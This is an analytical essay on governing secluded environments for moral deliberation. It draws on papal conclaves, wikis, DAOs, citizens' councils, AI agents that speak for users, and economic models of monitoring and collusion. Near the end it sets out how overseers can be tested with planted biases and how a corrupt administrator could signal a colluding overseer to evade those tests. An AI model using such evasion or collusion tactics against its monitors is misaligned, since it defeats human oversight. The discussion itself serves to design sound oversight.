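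Christiano would like to keep some of the discipline that competition provides, and suggests allowing competition where it is safe. He would much rather states compete to be great places to live than fight wars. But the qualities that make an environment pleasant to live in may not make it a good place to think.

A fixed budget would remove the reward for pleasing members, but it would also protect an administrator whose members were leaving for good reasons. An outside inquiry into any large loss of members would partly address this. Outsiders should also examine environments that hardly anyone leaves, because successful flattery would keep members content.

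### When agreement proves little

If five environments independently reach the same conclusion, outsiders will take it more seriously. This confidence is misplaced if the administrators share a model, a funder or an ideology. Gradwohl and colleagues show that two experts whose biases are certain to be identical are little better than one, whereas even a slight chance that either is honest makes them compete to reveal everything.

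Competition can help users even when suppliers are dishonest, as long as some weighted average of the suppliers' aims comes close to the user's own (Collina, Goel and colleagues, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, 2025). The paper gives the example of a doctor who consults AI assistants made by rival drug companies. Each assistant aims for good treatment but favours its own company's drugs. If these biases cancel out when averaged, competition can serve the doctor about as well as an unbiased assistant would.

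For example, suppose three administrators lean towards giving up fishing by 5, 2 and −4 points, where the minus sign means a lean towards continuing. Giving two-thirds of the weight to the second and one-third to the third produces an average of zero. If the leans were 5, 2 and 3 points, every weighted average would be at least 2 points, and competition would not protect against the part of the bias that all three share.

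Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist, using people's film ratings, their answers to opinion polls, and ethical judgments from an AI model that stood in for a person. In all three tests, a weighted combination of AI models matched the target answers better than any single model did. This is good evidence that models differ in useful ways, but the tests did not involve companies trying to keep their customers. The condition may also fail on some moral questions, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families.

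Agreement is most informative when the administrators wanted different answers. If an environment run by fishing towns and one run by vegetarians both conclude that fishing should stop, the towns' conclusion is stronger evidence. Administrators could disclose their funders, models and the instructions they give those models. A shared ideology is harder to disclose, because people seldom list assumptions that everyone around them accepts.

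### Meeting again after a long separation

Separate environments also have to deal with one another eventually. Christiano considers letting Alice and Bob deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, so that neither can manipulate the other. They might still trade or cooperate, but they couldn't really learn from each other. When they want to talk again, each has to consider that the other may have turned hostile. If one has, Christiano thinks it may be very hard to negotiate in good faith until they reach technological maturity, when neither has much more technology to discover.

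Even a small suspicion could stop people in different environments from talking to each other. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob has turned hostile. An honest conversation would be worth 1 to her, and a manipulative one −20. Talking then has an expected value of 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so she refuses, although Bob is probably honest. She would talk only if she thought the chance of hostility was below about 5%. Rejoining gets harder as the number of environments grows. A group that wanted to rejoin nine others, each with an independent 10% chance of hostility, would face a 61% chance that at least one was hostile.

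Christiano tentatively suggests that Alice and Bob could share details of their histories, so that each can see how the other reached their present views. They could easily forge these records afterwards, so each should give the other copies while they are apart, though this would reduce their privacy. He also suggests that each could join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins the other can trust. This would reduce doubts about the community, but its members might still hold beliefs that someone manipulated them into earlier.

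He suggests an early agreement against manipulation, which would also rule out racing ahead. Without it, Alice and Bob each have a reason to become smarter quickly to manipulate the other, which might push them to rely on AI systems they don't trust.

Power could also shift while Alice and Bob are separated. At the start, when neither knows who will end up stronger, both would gladly promise to treat each other with respect. But they deliberate slowly while competition speeds up, and by the time they are ready to agree, one may be vastly more powerful and have no reason to make the promise. A hasty agreement could avoid this, but it might take them far from the deliberation they wanted.

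Christiano calls his own remedies pretty weird. Alice and Bob could avoid learning who is winning until they have reached an agreement. They could also agree to divide their resources later, according to a detailed prediction of the deal they would have made without knowing who won. Or, if Alice won, she could simulate a world in which Bob won and negotiate with the simulated Bob, without knowing whether she herself was a simulation run by a victorious Bob. Christiano says he has no real account of how to cope with this problem, though he worries more about persuasion.

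The first two remedies would also need someone to run them. Whoever keeps the news from Alice and Bob has access control, and whoever builds the predictor can influence the agreement it predicts. Regular visits between environments seem more practical. Each group would then know people who had recently lived in the other environment, so the groups would have less reason to fear each other.

### Do decentralised bodies stay decentralised?

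A system of many environments protects participants only while control stays divided. According to the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", published in English in 1915, as voluntary organisations grow, a small group of early leaders comes to monopolise power and develops interests of its own. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this on 683 large wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together, using complete records from 2004 to April 2010.

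The results supported Michels. When a wiki's number of registered contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that it would add a new administrator fell by 19%, so tenfold growth would reduce the odds by about 38%. As wikis grew, administrators also did more administrative work and deleted more contributions from experienced members, even after Shaw and Hill allowed for how much those members wrote.

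Some of those deletions may have been justified, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis remained more democratic than others. In *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, Konieczny (2009) found many factors that prevent or slow the growth of oligarchy on Wikipedia. So the iron law seems to describe a strong tendency, not a certainty. Still, anybody could create an account on the wikis Shaw and Hill studied, which suggests that open membership alone does little to prevent entrenchment.

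Blockchain-based organisations are a harder test, because their designers set out to decentralise power. Members hold tradable tokens, which give them votes on how to manage shared software and money. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large, active organisations of this kind. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power.

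Some of the concentration came from safeguards. An outsider can buy many tokens just before a vote and sell them soon afterwards, so some organisations let people vote only with tokens they have locked away. None of the organisations in the study that did this had suffered such an attack. But the lock can last up to four years, so many members give their tokens to an intermediary, which pays them a share of the profits and does the voting. Pahari and colleagues found these shares of the vote:

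| Organisation | Intermediary | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancer | Aura | 65% |
| Angle | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | Convex | 46% |

Delegation, which lets members assign their votes to someone else, often concentrates power too. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that a single delegate held more than half of the delegated votes in the organisation ENS. It took 13 delegates to reach half in Compound and 16 in Uniswap. They partly blame the website where members choose delegates, which lists the most powerful first by default. Organisations that look separate can also share a powerful voter. The investment firm a16z was a prominent delegate in both Compound and Uniswap, and Convex appears twice in the table.

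These figures probably overstate the danger for protected environments, because tokens let rich people buy votes. One vote per person would prevent that, but people could still hand a tedious choice to a convenient agent. If most participants let the same AI assistant choose their environment, its developer could decide which environments grew, without running any of them. Pahari and colleagues found that delegation reduced concentration in one organisation, 0x, the only one that let members split their votes among several delegates. Participants could likewise take recommendations from several assistants, and a public directory could list environments in random order.

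### Who gains when the centre is weak

Samuel Bagg (2021), in *Fighting Power with Power*, explains why dividing control among private bodies may not protect ordinary people. He agrees that a powerful central bureaucracy is dangerous, but argues that a state with too little power lets already dominant groups extend their advantages by decentralised means. These groups don't need to coordinate, since a group can have concentrated power simply because its members are richer or better connected than other people.

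His main example is health care. Most European states provide it publicly, while the United States regulates a market of private insurers. Bagg argues that the American system gives private interests more chances to shape policy. Doctors' representatives promoted the insurance model, and Congress wrote the 2010 reform in close consultation with the industry, whose profits then rose sharply. When everyone uses a public service, they notice if it gets worse and know whom to blame. Bagg admits that public systems have failings too, and this comparison can't isolate the effect of central control. He uses the comparison to show that less state involvement doesn't always mean less capture, and that each policy area needs its own assessment.

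A system of protected environments with no central authority could develop in the same way. The richest environment could hire the best moderators, buy struggling rivals and set the terms on which environments exchange members. Poor communities might have only environments that a company funds for its own purposes. But Bagg also opposes putting everything under the state, because the state's opponents would then have few resources to resist it. He wants public and private power to balance each other. Clear rules would limit the size of private bodies, and groups that can't afford to challenge those bodies would get support. For protected environments, this might mean a cap on how many one owner may run, and public money for communities that want to start their own.

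Goldstein and Salib have more confidence in plural institutions. They argue that early advantages often fade, and that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel now dominates its industry worldwide. They also value democracy because it can correct errors. Voters can remove bad leaders without bloodshed and reverse bad policies even if they don't know which policy is best, because they only need to notice that things are going badly.

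Goldstein and Salib also want the state to break up firms that become too powerful, as it did with Standard Oil, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Whether error correction works for moral conclusions is a harder question. Voters can notice rising prices or a lost war, but participants whom an administrator has steered into a false moral view may feel that everything is going well. Their only warning might be disagreement from another environment, which would help only if they still thought the people there were worth listening to.

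## Environments run by their own participants

Participants who distrust every outside administrator could run the environment themselves. They could vote on which questions to consider, take turns chairing, hire and dismiss the staff, and decide what their filters block. They would not have to please a minister or shareholders, and they would bear the consequences of their own conclusions.

Steering power is hard to measure when a group runs its own environment, because the measure holds the participants fixed while the administrator's wishes change, and here they are the same people. But sixty people can't all chair a meeting or read every rejected message, so they have to give these tasks to a few members, each of whom can steer the rest. The group therefore still needs rules about who does these tasks and for how long.

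### How a conclave divides the work

The papal conclave, the closed meeting at which cardinals elect a pope, has the most developed rules of this kind. *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) set out the current system, and *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) amended it six days before Benedict's resignation took effect. During the election, the cardinals may not read newspapers, watch television or exchange messages with anyone outside.

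The cardinals do most of the administrator's work themselves. The Camerlengo, who looks after the Church's property between popes, handles daily business with three assistants. The assistants are electors chosen by lot and replaced every three days.

| Task | Who does it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approving doctors, cooks and other staff | The Camerlengo and the three assistants | Staff must swear secrecy |
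| Permitting contact with outsiders | The Camerlengo and the three assistants | Only for grave and urgent reasons |
| Deciding more important practical matters | The electors together | They may not alter the election rules |
| Proposing candidates | Every elector, by writing a name | No pacts or promises of votes |
| Counting the votes | Three electors picked by lot | Three more, also picked by lot, check the count |
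| Ending the election | Two-thirds of those voting | Nobody can lower the threshold |

The short terms make it hard for a faction to keep control of the assistants' posts. A faction with a third of the electors in each of the three ranks of cardinal has about a 26% chance of filling at least two of the three posts in any one term, but less than a 2% chance of doing so three terms in a row. Faking the count would be even harder. A faction with 40 of 120 electors would fill all six counting and checking posts about once in 950 draws, and the other electors write down each vote as they hear it read out.

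Agenda control hardly exists, because an elector may write any name, including a non-cardinal's. Nobody can expel an elector "for any reason or pretext", and one who leaves because of illness may come back. The cardinals also choose the two clergymen who address them on the problems facing the Church.

The staff swear never to reveal anything about the voting and not to record anything. The 1996 wording left the penalty for breaking the oath to the next pope, but Benedict XVI made excommunication automatic. Staff must also leave the chapel before the cardinals begin to fill in their ballots. The deputies and the court clerk in the American jury cases had far more chance to influence the jurors, who had not chosen them. A secular environment would have to rely on contracts and fines, because excommunication would mean little to most of its cooks and technicians.

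The electors may not change the substance of the rules even if they all agree, but a majority can settle doubts about what the rules mean, and settling a doubt can come close to changing a rule. The 1996 text allows at most 120 electors, but 133 took part in 2025, after the cardinals declared that Pope Francis had waived the limit by appointing more. This was a sensible reading that avoided excluding legitimate cardinals, but a group with worse motives could use the same power.

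A mistake in the original rules shows why changes are forbidden. John Paul II's rules let an absolute majority of the electors decide, after roughly 33 failed ballots, that an absolute majority could choose the pope. With 120 electors, a faction of 61 could have waited about two weeks and then won without persuading anyone else. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot in 2007 and confirmed it in 2013.

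The conclave is weaker evidence for moral reflection than its long history suggests. The cardinals share a religion, and they choose a person rather than decide what is valuable. They also burn the ballots, and no one may open the sealed record of the results without a pope's permission, so the public can't check that the cardinals followed the rules.

### When the town held the keys

Medieval cardinals had much less control over their own seclusion. After Pope Clement IV died at Viterbo, north of Rome, in 1268, they failed for more than a year to choose a successor. According to *Sede Vacante*, a history hosted by California State University, Northridge, the captain of the people, one of the town's leaders, locked them in the bishop's palace in 1270. The palace had no toilets, and townspeople harassed the cardinals on their way to the ones outside. The cardinals excommunicated the officials,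 demanded a door, and took about sixteen more months to choose Gregory X.

The lock-in pressured the cardinals to finish, but there is little sign that it affected whom they chose. The town's leaders supported Charles of Anjou, the king of Sicily, who wanted a pope who would back his planned attack on Constantinople, but Gregory disappointed him. The cardinals also kept receiving visitors and letters, so their jailers never fully controlled access to them.

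Ten years later, the same town did pick a side. Pope Nicholas III, an Orsini who had spent his reign limiting Charles's influence, died in 1280. According to CSUN's *Sede Vacante 1280-1281*, Riccardo Annibaldi, an enemy of the Orsini who had an understanding with Charles, then expelled Nicholas's nephew from the town's highest office and took it himself. This put his party in charge of managing the election.

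Thirteen cardinals were present and a candidate needed nine votes, so five cardinals could block anyone. The three Orsini cardinals therefore needed only two allies. After more than four months of deadlock, a mob led by Annibaldi broke into the palace and seized two of the Orsini cardinals. It released one after three days, once he had accepted its terms, and held the other until the election was over. Without him, a candidate needed only eight votes from the remaining twelve cardinals, so the four left from a block of five could no longer prevent an election. The cardinals elected a Frenchman friendly to Charles.

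In 1274 Gregory X had issued rules that secluded the cardinals and cut their food the longer they took to elect a pope, but his successors had withdrawn the rules by 1280. Hunger at least puts pressure on every side to compromise, though probably most on the old and sick. The officials of Viterbo could remove particular voters, which was more useful to an ambitious king than hunger.

Outsiders could also influence a conclave through one of its participants. Until the early twentieth century, the Catholic monarchs of Austria, France and Spain each claimed a right to veto a candidate, and a friendly cardinal would announce the veto to the others. In 1903, Cardinal Puzyna of Kraków did this for the Austrian emperor against Cardinal Rampolla, who was leading. Rampolla gained a vote afterwards but never reached the required two-thirds, and historians still disagree about how much the veto mattered.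 The winner, Pius X, banned the practice in 1904. John Paul II's version of the conclave rules forbids electors to pass on a government's veto even "under the guise of a simple desire".

Such a ban can stop a public announcement more easily than a private hint. An elector who secretly serves a government can still argue for its candidate, and his colleagues will assume he is giving his own opinion. Self-administration removes the outside administrator, but it doesn't stop outsiders from controlling some of the participants.

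### East Belgium's council of former members

In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region, which has fewer than 80,000 people, created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people who serve for 18 months. A lottery picks them from people who have already sat on a citizens' assembly. The council chooses a question and a separate assembly, newly drawn from the public, answers it. The council then tracks what politicians do with the assembly's recommendations. Parliament must debate them and give reasons for any it rejects.

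Former members know from experience how a badly framed question can constrain an assembly. They have no vote on the answer, and their terms end before they can gain much influence. The arrangement still gives 24 people real control over the agenda. Because they volunteered for both an assembly and the council, they are probably keener on deliberation than their neighbours and may overlook reasons to distrust it.

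The council is also less independent than it looks. Parliament pays for it, provides the official who runs its daily business, and could repeal the law that created it. These limits matter less for an advisory body than for one whose conclusions bind everybody.

The council's first members couldn't all be former assembly members, because the region had held only one earlier assembly, on childcare. The six parties in parliament each named one member, six more came from that assembly, and a lottery drew 12 from the public. So the politicians whom the council was meant to advise chose a quarter of the first agenda-setters.

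### Who writes the first rules?

Participants can't vote on the rules until somebody has decided who the participants are and how to count their votes, and they can't vote on those decisions either. Every group that governs itself starts with some version of this problem.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic answer in *The Social Contract* (1762). A newly forming people can't yet see how good laws would benefit it, because it would take good laws to teach it this. So it needs a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who understands human passions without sharing them. The lawgiver drafts the laws but holds no office under them, because Rousseau thought that anyone who did both would write the laws to serve his own passions. His examples include Lycurgus, who gave up his throne before giving Sparta its laws, and the Greek cities that asked foreigners to write theirs. The lawgiver's draft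 has no force until the people freely vote for it.

This removes one motive for writing biased rules, since the lawgiver can't use them to gain power. But he still has moral opinions, and he can still steer the outcome. Suppose that 60% of participants will eventually favour giving up meat. The group will keep eating it if the founding rules require a two-thirds majority for any change, but will stop if they require only a simple majority. A lawgiver who can foresee this has a steering power of 1, even if he leaves on the first day.

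The vote on the draft is a weak safeguard because, as Rousseau argued, people can't judge laws well until they have lived under them. He concluded that lawgivers, who could use neither force nor argument to win people over, had to claim divine authority for their own wisdom. That advice fits poorly with a setting meant to protect people from manipulation. Rousseau also doesn't explain how people who haven't yet lived under good laws would find a lawgiver or tell a real one from a fraud.

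A pope is something like Rousseau's lawgiver, because he writes the rules for the conclave that elects his successor and can't vote in it. But he also appoints the electors. Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 cardinals who voted in 2025, more than the 89 needed to elect a pope. An environment would match Rousseau's idea more closely if the person who wrote its rules didn't also choose its first members, who could be picked by lottery.

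Founders can also make their mistakes easier to correct. The first rules could expire after two years unless participants, who by then would have some experience, voted to keep them. Amendments could apply only to questions the group hadn't yet begun to discuss, so a majority couldn't lower the threshold during an argument it was losing. The founders would still decide how hard it is to amend the rules, and any threshold they chose would favor somebody.

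### Leaders nobody elected

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, argued that a group can't avoid the problem by having no formal rules or officers. She wrote the essay in the early 1970s about the women's liberation groups she had belonged to, many of which rejected leaders on principle. Freeman thought they got leaders anyway, because any group that stays together develops some structure, and if the structure is informal, only a few people know how it works.

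These leaders were usually friends who happened to be active in the same group. They talked between meetings, listened more closely to one another than to other people, and arrived with their minds made up. They hadn't plotted anything, but because nobody had elected them, the other members had no way to dismiss them. It was also hard to complain about them, since the group officially had no leaders.

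A small group that votes together can decide a close question, just as seven planted members could have done in the Irish assembly. Long seclusion would give such groups plenty of time to form. The conclave bans pacts to prevent this, and its secret ballot helps because no elector can check that another has kept his promise, but friends can still persuade one another in conversation.

Freeman's evidence came from her own experience. Cathy Levine, also in the movement, replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small groups of friends were a strength, and that formal organisation would bring back the domination women were trying to escape. Friendship does make it easier to admit an embarrassing doubt, which matters in moral reflection. But Levine's reply works better for a voluntary group that anyone can leave than for one whose conclusions bind people outside it. Shaw and Hill's study of wikis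 also found that early leaders became entrenched in communities anyone could join.

Freeman's remedies were to delegate specific tasks openly, hold the people who do them accountable to the group, share information and authority widely, and rotate jobs. She warned that rotating jobs too quickly leaves people no time to learn them. Power may then pass to whoever stays, such as the permanent official in East Belgium or the Camerlengo, who keeps his post while his assistants change every three days. A protected environment could use overlapping terms of several months and make its permanent staff reapply for their jobs.

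### Whose voice is a personal AI's?

Running an environment takes time that participants would rather spend reflecting, so they may want AI systems to share the work. Each participant could set the rules for her own AI filter. This spreads out control over access, provided that the filters make different mistakes. Suppose each of twenty filters has a 90% chance of wrongly blocking a good new argument. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one participant sees the argument and can tell the others. If all twenty filters use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. Even a filter that obeys its owner could block moral changes she would have welcomed, as Dai feared.

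A personal AI could also take part in discussions on its user's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website of the same name. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At set intervals, it joins discussions without asking her, writes an opinion in her name, and ranks statements the agents have drafted for the whole group. A voting rule picks the winning statement, and the user can correct her agent's work at any time.

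Opinions written from an agent's notes were more alike than opinions that followed a fresh interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747), so even a user's own agent may not sound like that user.

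Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may hold more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with their opinions or may never have checked them.

The corrections users did make suggest where some of the distortion came from. One common correction was to soften a claim that was too absolute, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". The platform instructs its agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging, so these users were probably correcting a style the platform had imposed. The platform also chose the model behind these agents, and another AI model decided which of an agent's actions to highlight in the user's weekly email. Low and colleagues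 give no sign of having wanted particular conclusions. An operator who did want them could shift every hosted agent's opinions at once by adding a sentence to the instructions.

One result is more favourable to control by participants. When the agents both drafted and ranked the group statements, one AI judge found the winner more representative than a single model's statement in 62% of clear comparisons, and a second judge did in 93%. When a central model wrote the drafts and the agents only ranked them, the figures were 24% and 36%. The test covered only ten discussions and the judges differed widely, but it suggests that the winning statement represents the group less well when the agents give up the drafting.

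For now, having AI agents speak for participants looks closer to control by the system's maker than to self-administration, because participants neither write the agents' instructions nor check most of what the agents say. Participants could take back some control by voting on the instructions, using models from several companies, and requiring a fresh interview before an agent speaks on a new question. They would still depend on the companies that trained the models, and the interviews would use up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

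Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a group has no fixed will for a machine to measure, and that any summary of its will depends on design choices. They would use AI summaries to help people understand themselves and one another, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions. For a similar reason, John Paul II abolished a procedure that let cardinals delegate the choice of pope to a small committee, as they had at Viterbo in 1271. He thought it weakened each elector's responsibility, because most of them no longer had to express a choice personally. Under the same principle, a participant's AI could draft and propose, but she would have to cast the final vote herself, and the group could settle only as many questions as its members had time to think about.

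## Who oversees the overseers

Participants who run their own environment still rely on chairs, permanent staff and the makers of their AI systems, so somebody has to watch those people. States, companies and rival administrators need watching too. But an overseer strong enough to restrain an administrator could also do some steering of its own, and would then seem to need an overseer as well. This is the regress of overseers. As an argument, it has four premises:

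1. An administrator who can steer a reflection needs an overseer.
2. An overseer who can restrain an administrator has power too.
3. Anyone with power needs an overseer.
4. Each overseer must be someone new, not a person already in the chain.

If all four premises are true, the chain of overseers never ends. Nobody can supply endless overseers, so in practice the chain stops at someone whom nobody watches, and that person could undo the protection everyone else provides. People often leave out the fourth premise when they state the problem, but the argument needs it because otherwise two bodies could watch each other.

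### Guardians, masters and experts

Plato's *Republic* describes a city ruled by specially trained guardians. When Socrates remarks that guardians must not get drunk, his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. About five hundred years later, the Roman poet Juvenal took the opposite view, that a husband who distrusted his wife would gain nothing by setting guards over her because he couldn't trust the guards either. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) disagrees with both in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He thinks leaders plainly need oversight, and that the real issue is how well it can work.

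Kant came closer to stating the whole argument in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He wrote that people who live together need a master because each of them wants laws for everyone but is tempted to exempt himself. The master can only come from the human race, so he is "himself an animal, and needs a master". Electing several rulers doesn't help, since each will abuse his freedom if nobody stands above him. Kant concluded that a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as humanity, but this leaves open how close to a complete solution people can get.

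The difficulty Kant raises is selfishness, so a perfectly unselfish overseer would avoid it. In *Making truth safe for democracy*, the political philosopher David Estlund raises a problem that even this overseer would face. He supposes that some political claims are morally true and that a few people know the truth much better than the rest, and he accepts that good institutions can often control temptation. But he asks, "Who will know the knowers?", and answers that no one is recognisable enough as an expert for all reasonable citizens to accept them.

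*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* uses the example of a true religion whose followers therefore know best how to govern. If knowledge entitled people to rule, these believers would be entitled to rule everyone who mistakenly doubts them. The doubters could reply that the believers may well be correct, but that this doesn't make them the boss.

A board of moral experts would have the same trouble overseeing a reflection on whether to eat animals. Vegetarians and farmers would nominate different experts, and whoever chose between the lists would largely be choosing the answer. But an overseer needs to notice missing studies and moderators who take sides, which it can do without knowing how much animals matter. People with opposite moral views can often agree on who is good at this. Estlund's objection is therefore much stronger against overseers who judge conclusions than against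 those who check procedures.

### Honest people, voters and a ring of guards

Some economists call a set of rules self-enforcing when nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Hurwicz objects that this definition considers only the moves that the rules allow. An administrator might gain nothing from any permitted change to a briefing but gain a lot by bribing a moderator. Rules hold only if breaking them is less attractive than following them, and usually someone has to make breaking them less attractive.

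Hurwicz describes several ways to oversee guardians without an endless chain of further guardians. A few need no guard, such as car-park devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Others rely on people he calls intervenors, who have the power to discipline lower guardians and the ethical standards to use it properly. He thinks intervenors may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them.

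Their rarity matters less if one honest overseer is enough. Suppose one candidate in five is an intervenor and nobody can tell which. A board of five people picked at random has a 67% chance of including at least one intervenor, but only a 6% chance of having a majority. An honest minority can therefore do far more on a board where any member may publish evidence than on one that must vote first. Dishonest members could publish misleading evidence too, so no single member should also be able to halt the reflection.

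Where there are no intervenors, Hurwicz's answer is voters. When the officials who enforce a law and their supervisors are all corrupt, voters can remove supervisors who hold elected office, which gives those supervisors a selfish reason to make the officials behave. Ambition can have a similar effect. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation, which advanced their own careers.

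He also imagines three guards in a ring. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The ring needs no fourth guard, so it contradicts the premise that each overseer must be someone new. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers the ring vulnerable to collusion, partly because the guards indirectly control their own guards. For example, if guard 3 wants to report guard 2, guard 2 can threaten to report guard 1 unless guard 1 finds fault with guard 3.

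### Testing whether anyone is looking

Overseers also achieve little unless they look, and *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains why ordinary pay doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can earn it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

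Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wages. American airport security tests inspectors in a similar way by adding images of bombs to their screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near their own officers.

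The two payments have to reflect how often each answer is correct. In Rahman's model, the smallest payments that stop idleness from being the better choice are

payment for correctly reporting "clean" = cost of checking ÷ share of cases left alone

payment for correctly reporting "slanted" = cost of checking ÷ share of cases altered

Suppose a tester slants one briefing in ten, and checking a briefing properly costs the overseer $1,000 worth of effort. The payments are then about $1,111 for passing an untouched briefing and $10,000 for catching a slanted one. An overseer who checks every briefing receives $2,000 on average, which leaves $1,000 after subtracting the effort. An overseer who reads nothing and always answers "clean", or always answers "slanted", also makes $1,000 on average. Raising both payments by a fifth makes checking pay better than guessing, because checking then leaves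 $1,400 and guessing only $1,200. The payment for catching a slanted briefing has to be larger when tests are rarer, and would have to be at least $1 million if the tester slanted only one briefing in a thousand.

Rahman also addresses the regress. If an overseer cheats in a way that no test of the reports could detect, those reports must be as informative as honest checking would make them, and they still expose the people being watched. The employer can therefore accept the shortcut. The overseer might then find a further shortcut, but under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of options, this process ends.

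The proof needs someone like Ann, who designs the tests and keeps them secret. Rahman admits that the scheme fails if the worker tells the overseer what the employer has asked him to do.

### Why overseers make deals

The economist Jean Tirole warned in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) that supervisors may collude with the people they supervise. In his model, a supervisor can find evidence that a worker wants hidden, and can suppress it but not forge it. Suppose a slanted briefing is worth $1 million to an administrator, and the overseer would earn $50,000 for reporting it. Any bribe between those figures would leave both better off than an honest report. To rule out a deal, the reward would have to rise to $1 million. The bribe could also be a well-paid job next year, which is much harder to trace than cash.

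Reliable evidence can make collusion less of a problem. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) studied a supervisor who monitors a worker's effort, and found that possible collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which nobody can forge. This doesn't always hold, since collusion was still costly in Tirole's model, where the supervisor also had hard evidence. But Kessler's result is a reason to have overseers work from complete records of rejected messages and edited drafts instead of their impressions of a meeting.

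Strulovici considers a chain of overseers in which each monitors the one before. To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing a wrongdoer must be at least as large as the fine the wrongdoer would pay. But a large reward tempts the overseer to make accusations without investigating, so the next overseer must be able to get her fined for baseless ones. She would pay a bribe to avoid that fine, so the next overseer needs an even larger reward, which tempts him to make baseless accusations too.

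Because investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, the rewards have to grow by at least a fixed proportion at each level. Suppose an investigation costs 1 unit and finds wrongdoing 80% of the time, and society can't pay any reward above 10 units. Strulovici's formula then requires each reward to be at least 2% larger than the last, so rewards that start at 1 unit would pass the limit within about 115 levels. Nobody would build so many levels, but a failure at the last level removes honest oversight at every earlier one. An overseer who expects no honest check on her own work has no reason to investigate honestly, so the overseer before her has no honest check either.

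Strulovici concludes that, under these assumptions, no one will guard the guardians. The assumptions are harsh, because nobody in the model has scruples and every neighbouring pair can make a secret deal. He takes the result to show how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. He adds that several overseers at each level might make collusion harder, though they would have to agree on what they had found.

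### Planting biases in a protected environment

Rahman's idea could work in a protected environment if the tests make deals difficult. Here is one way to run them:

1. A testing team takes the administrator's real draft briefing on eating animals and makes two altered copies. One lacks the best study in favour of giving up meat, and the other lacks the best study against.
2. A lottery decides whether the overseer receives the original or an altered copy. The team seals a record of the result and gives it to an outside body.
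3. The overseer reports any slant it finds, without contacting the administrator or the team.
4. The team removes the planted slant before any participant reads the briefing.
5. At the end of the year, the outside body opens the records and publishes the overseer's score.

Twenty planted biases would usually be enough to tell a careful overseer from a careless one. If the pass mark is 12, an overseer who catches 80% of biases has a 1% chance of failing, while one who catches 40% has about a 6% chance of passing. An overseer who catches 18 of 20 biases towards giving up meat but only 9 of 20 against it is probably not just careless but favours a particular conclusion.

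A corrupt administrator could try to help a corrupt overseer pass the test by putting a certain phrase in every briefing it has slanted, as a signal to let that briefing through. Because the testers start from the administrator's own drafts, their altered copies would contain the phrase too, and an overseer who obeyed the signal would miss planted biases as well as real ones. The administrator could get around this check by privately telling the overseer exactly which sentence to ignore. Drawing the overseer for each briefing from a large pool, at the last minute, would make such messages harder to arrange.

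An overseer who finds a real slant also deserves to be paid, even though it won't appear in the sealed record of planted biases. Somebody must then decide whether the slant is real, which brings back some of the discretion the test was meant to remove. Planted biases work best where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, as with a missing study or a filter that rejects more messages from one side. They can't show whether an overseer is right to call a photograph of a slaughterhouse unfair, because participants may disagree about that for moral reasons.

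The testers also need watching, since they could leak the answers to the overseers. But they never choose what participants read, and outsiders can check the scores against the sealed records without trusting the testers' judgment. If an overseer scores perfectly on planted biases but critics keep finding real ones it missed, a leak is a likely explanation.

### Getting rid of bad rulers

The regress looks most hopeless to someone searching for the right person to put at the top. Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, thought that this search had confused political philosophy since Plato. Asked "Who should rule?", people might answer the wisest, the best or the majority, but the wisest person might decide that the best should rule, and the majority might vote for a tyrant. Popper wanted to ask instead how institutions can prevent bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much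 damage.

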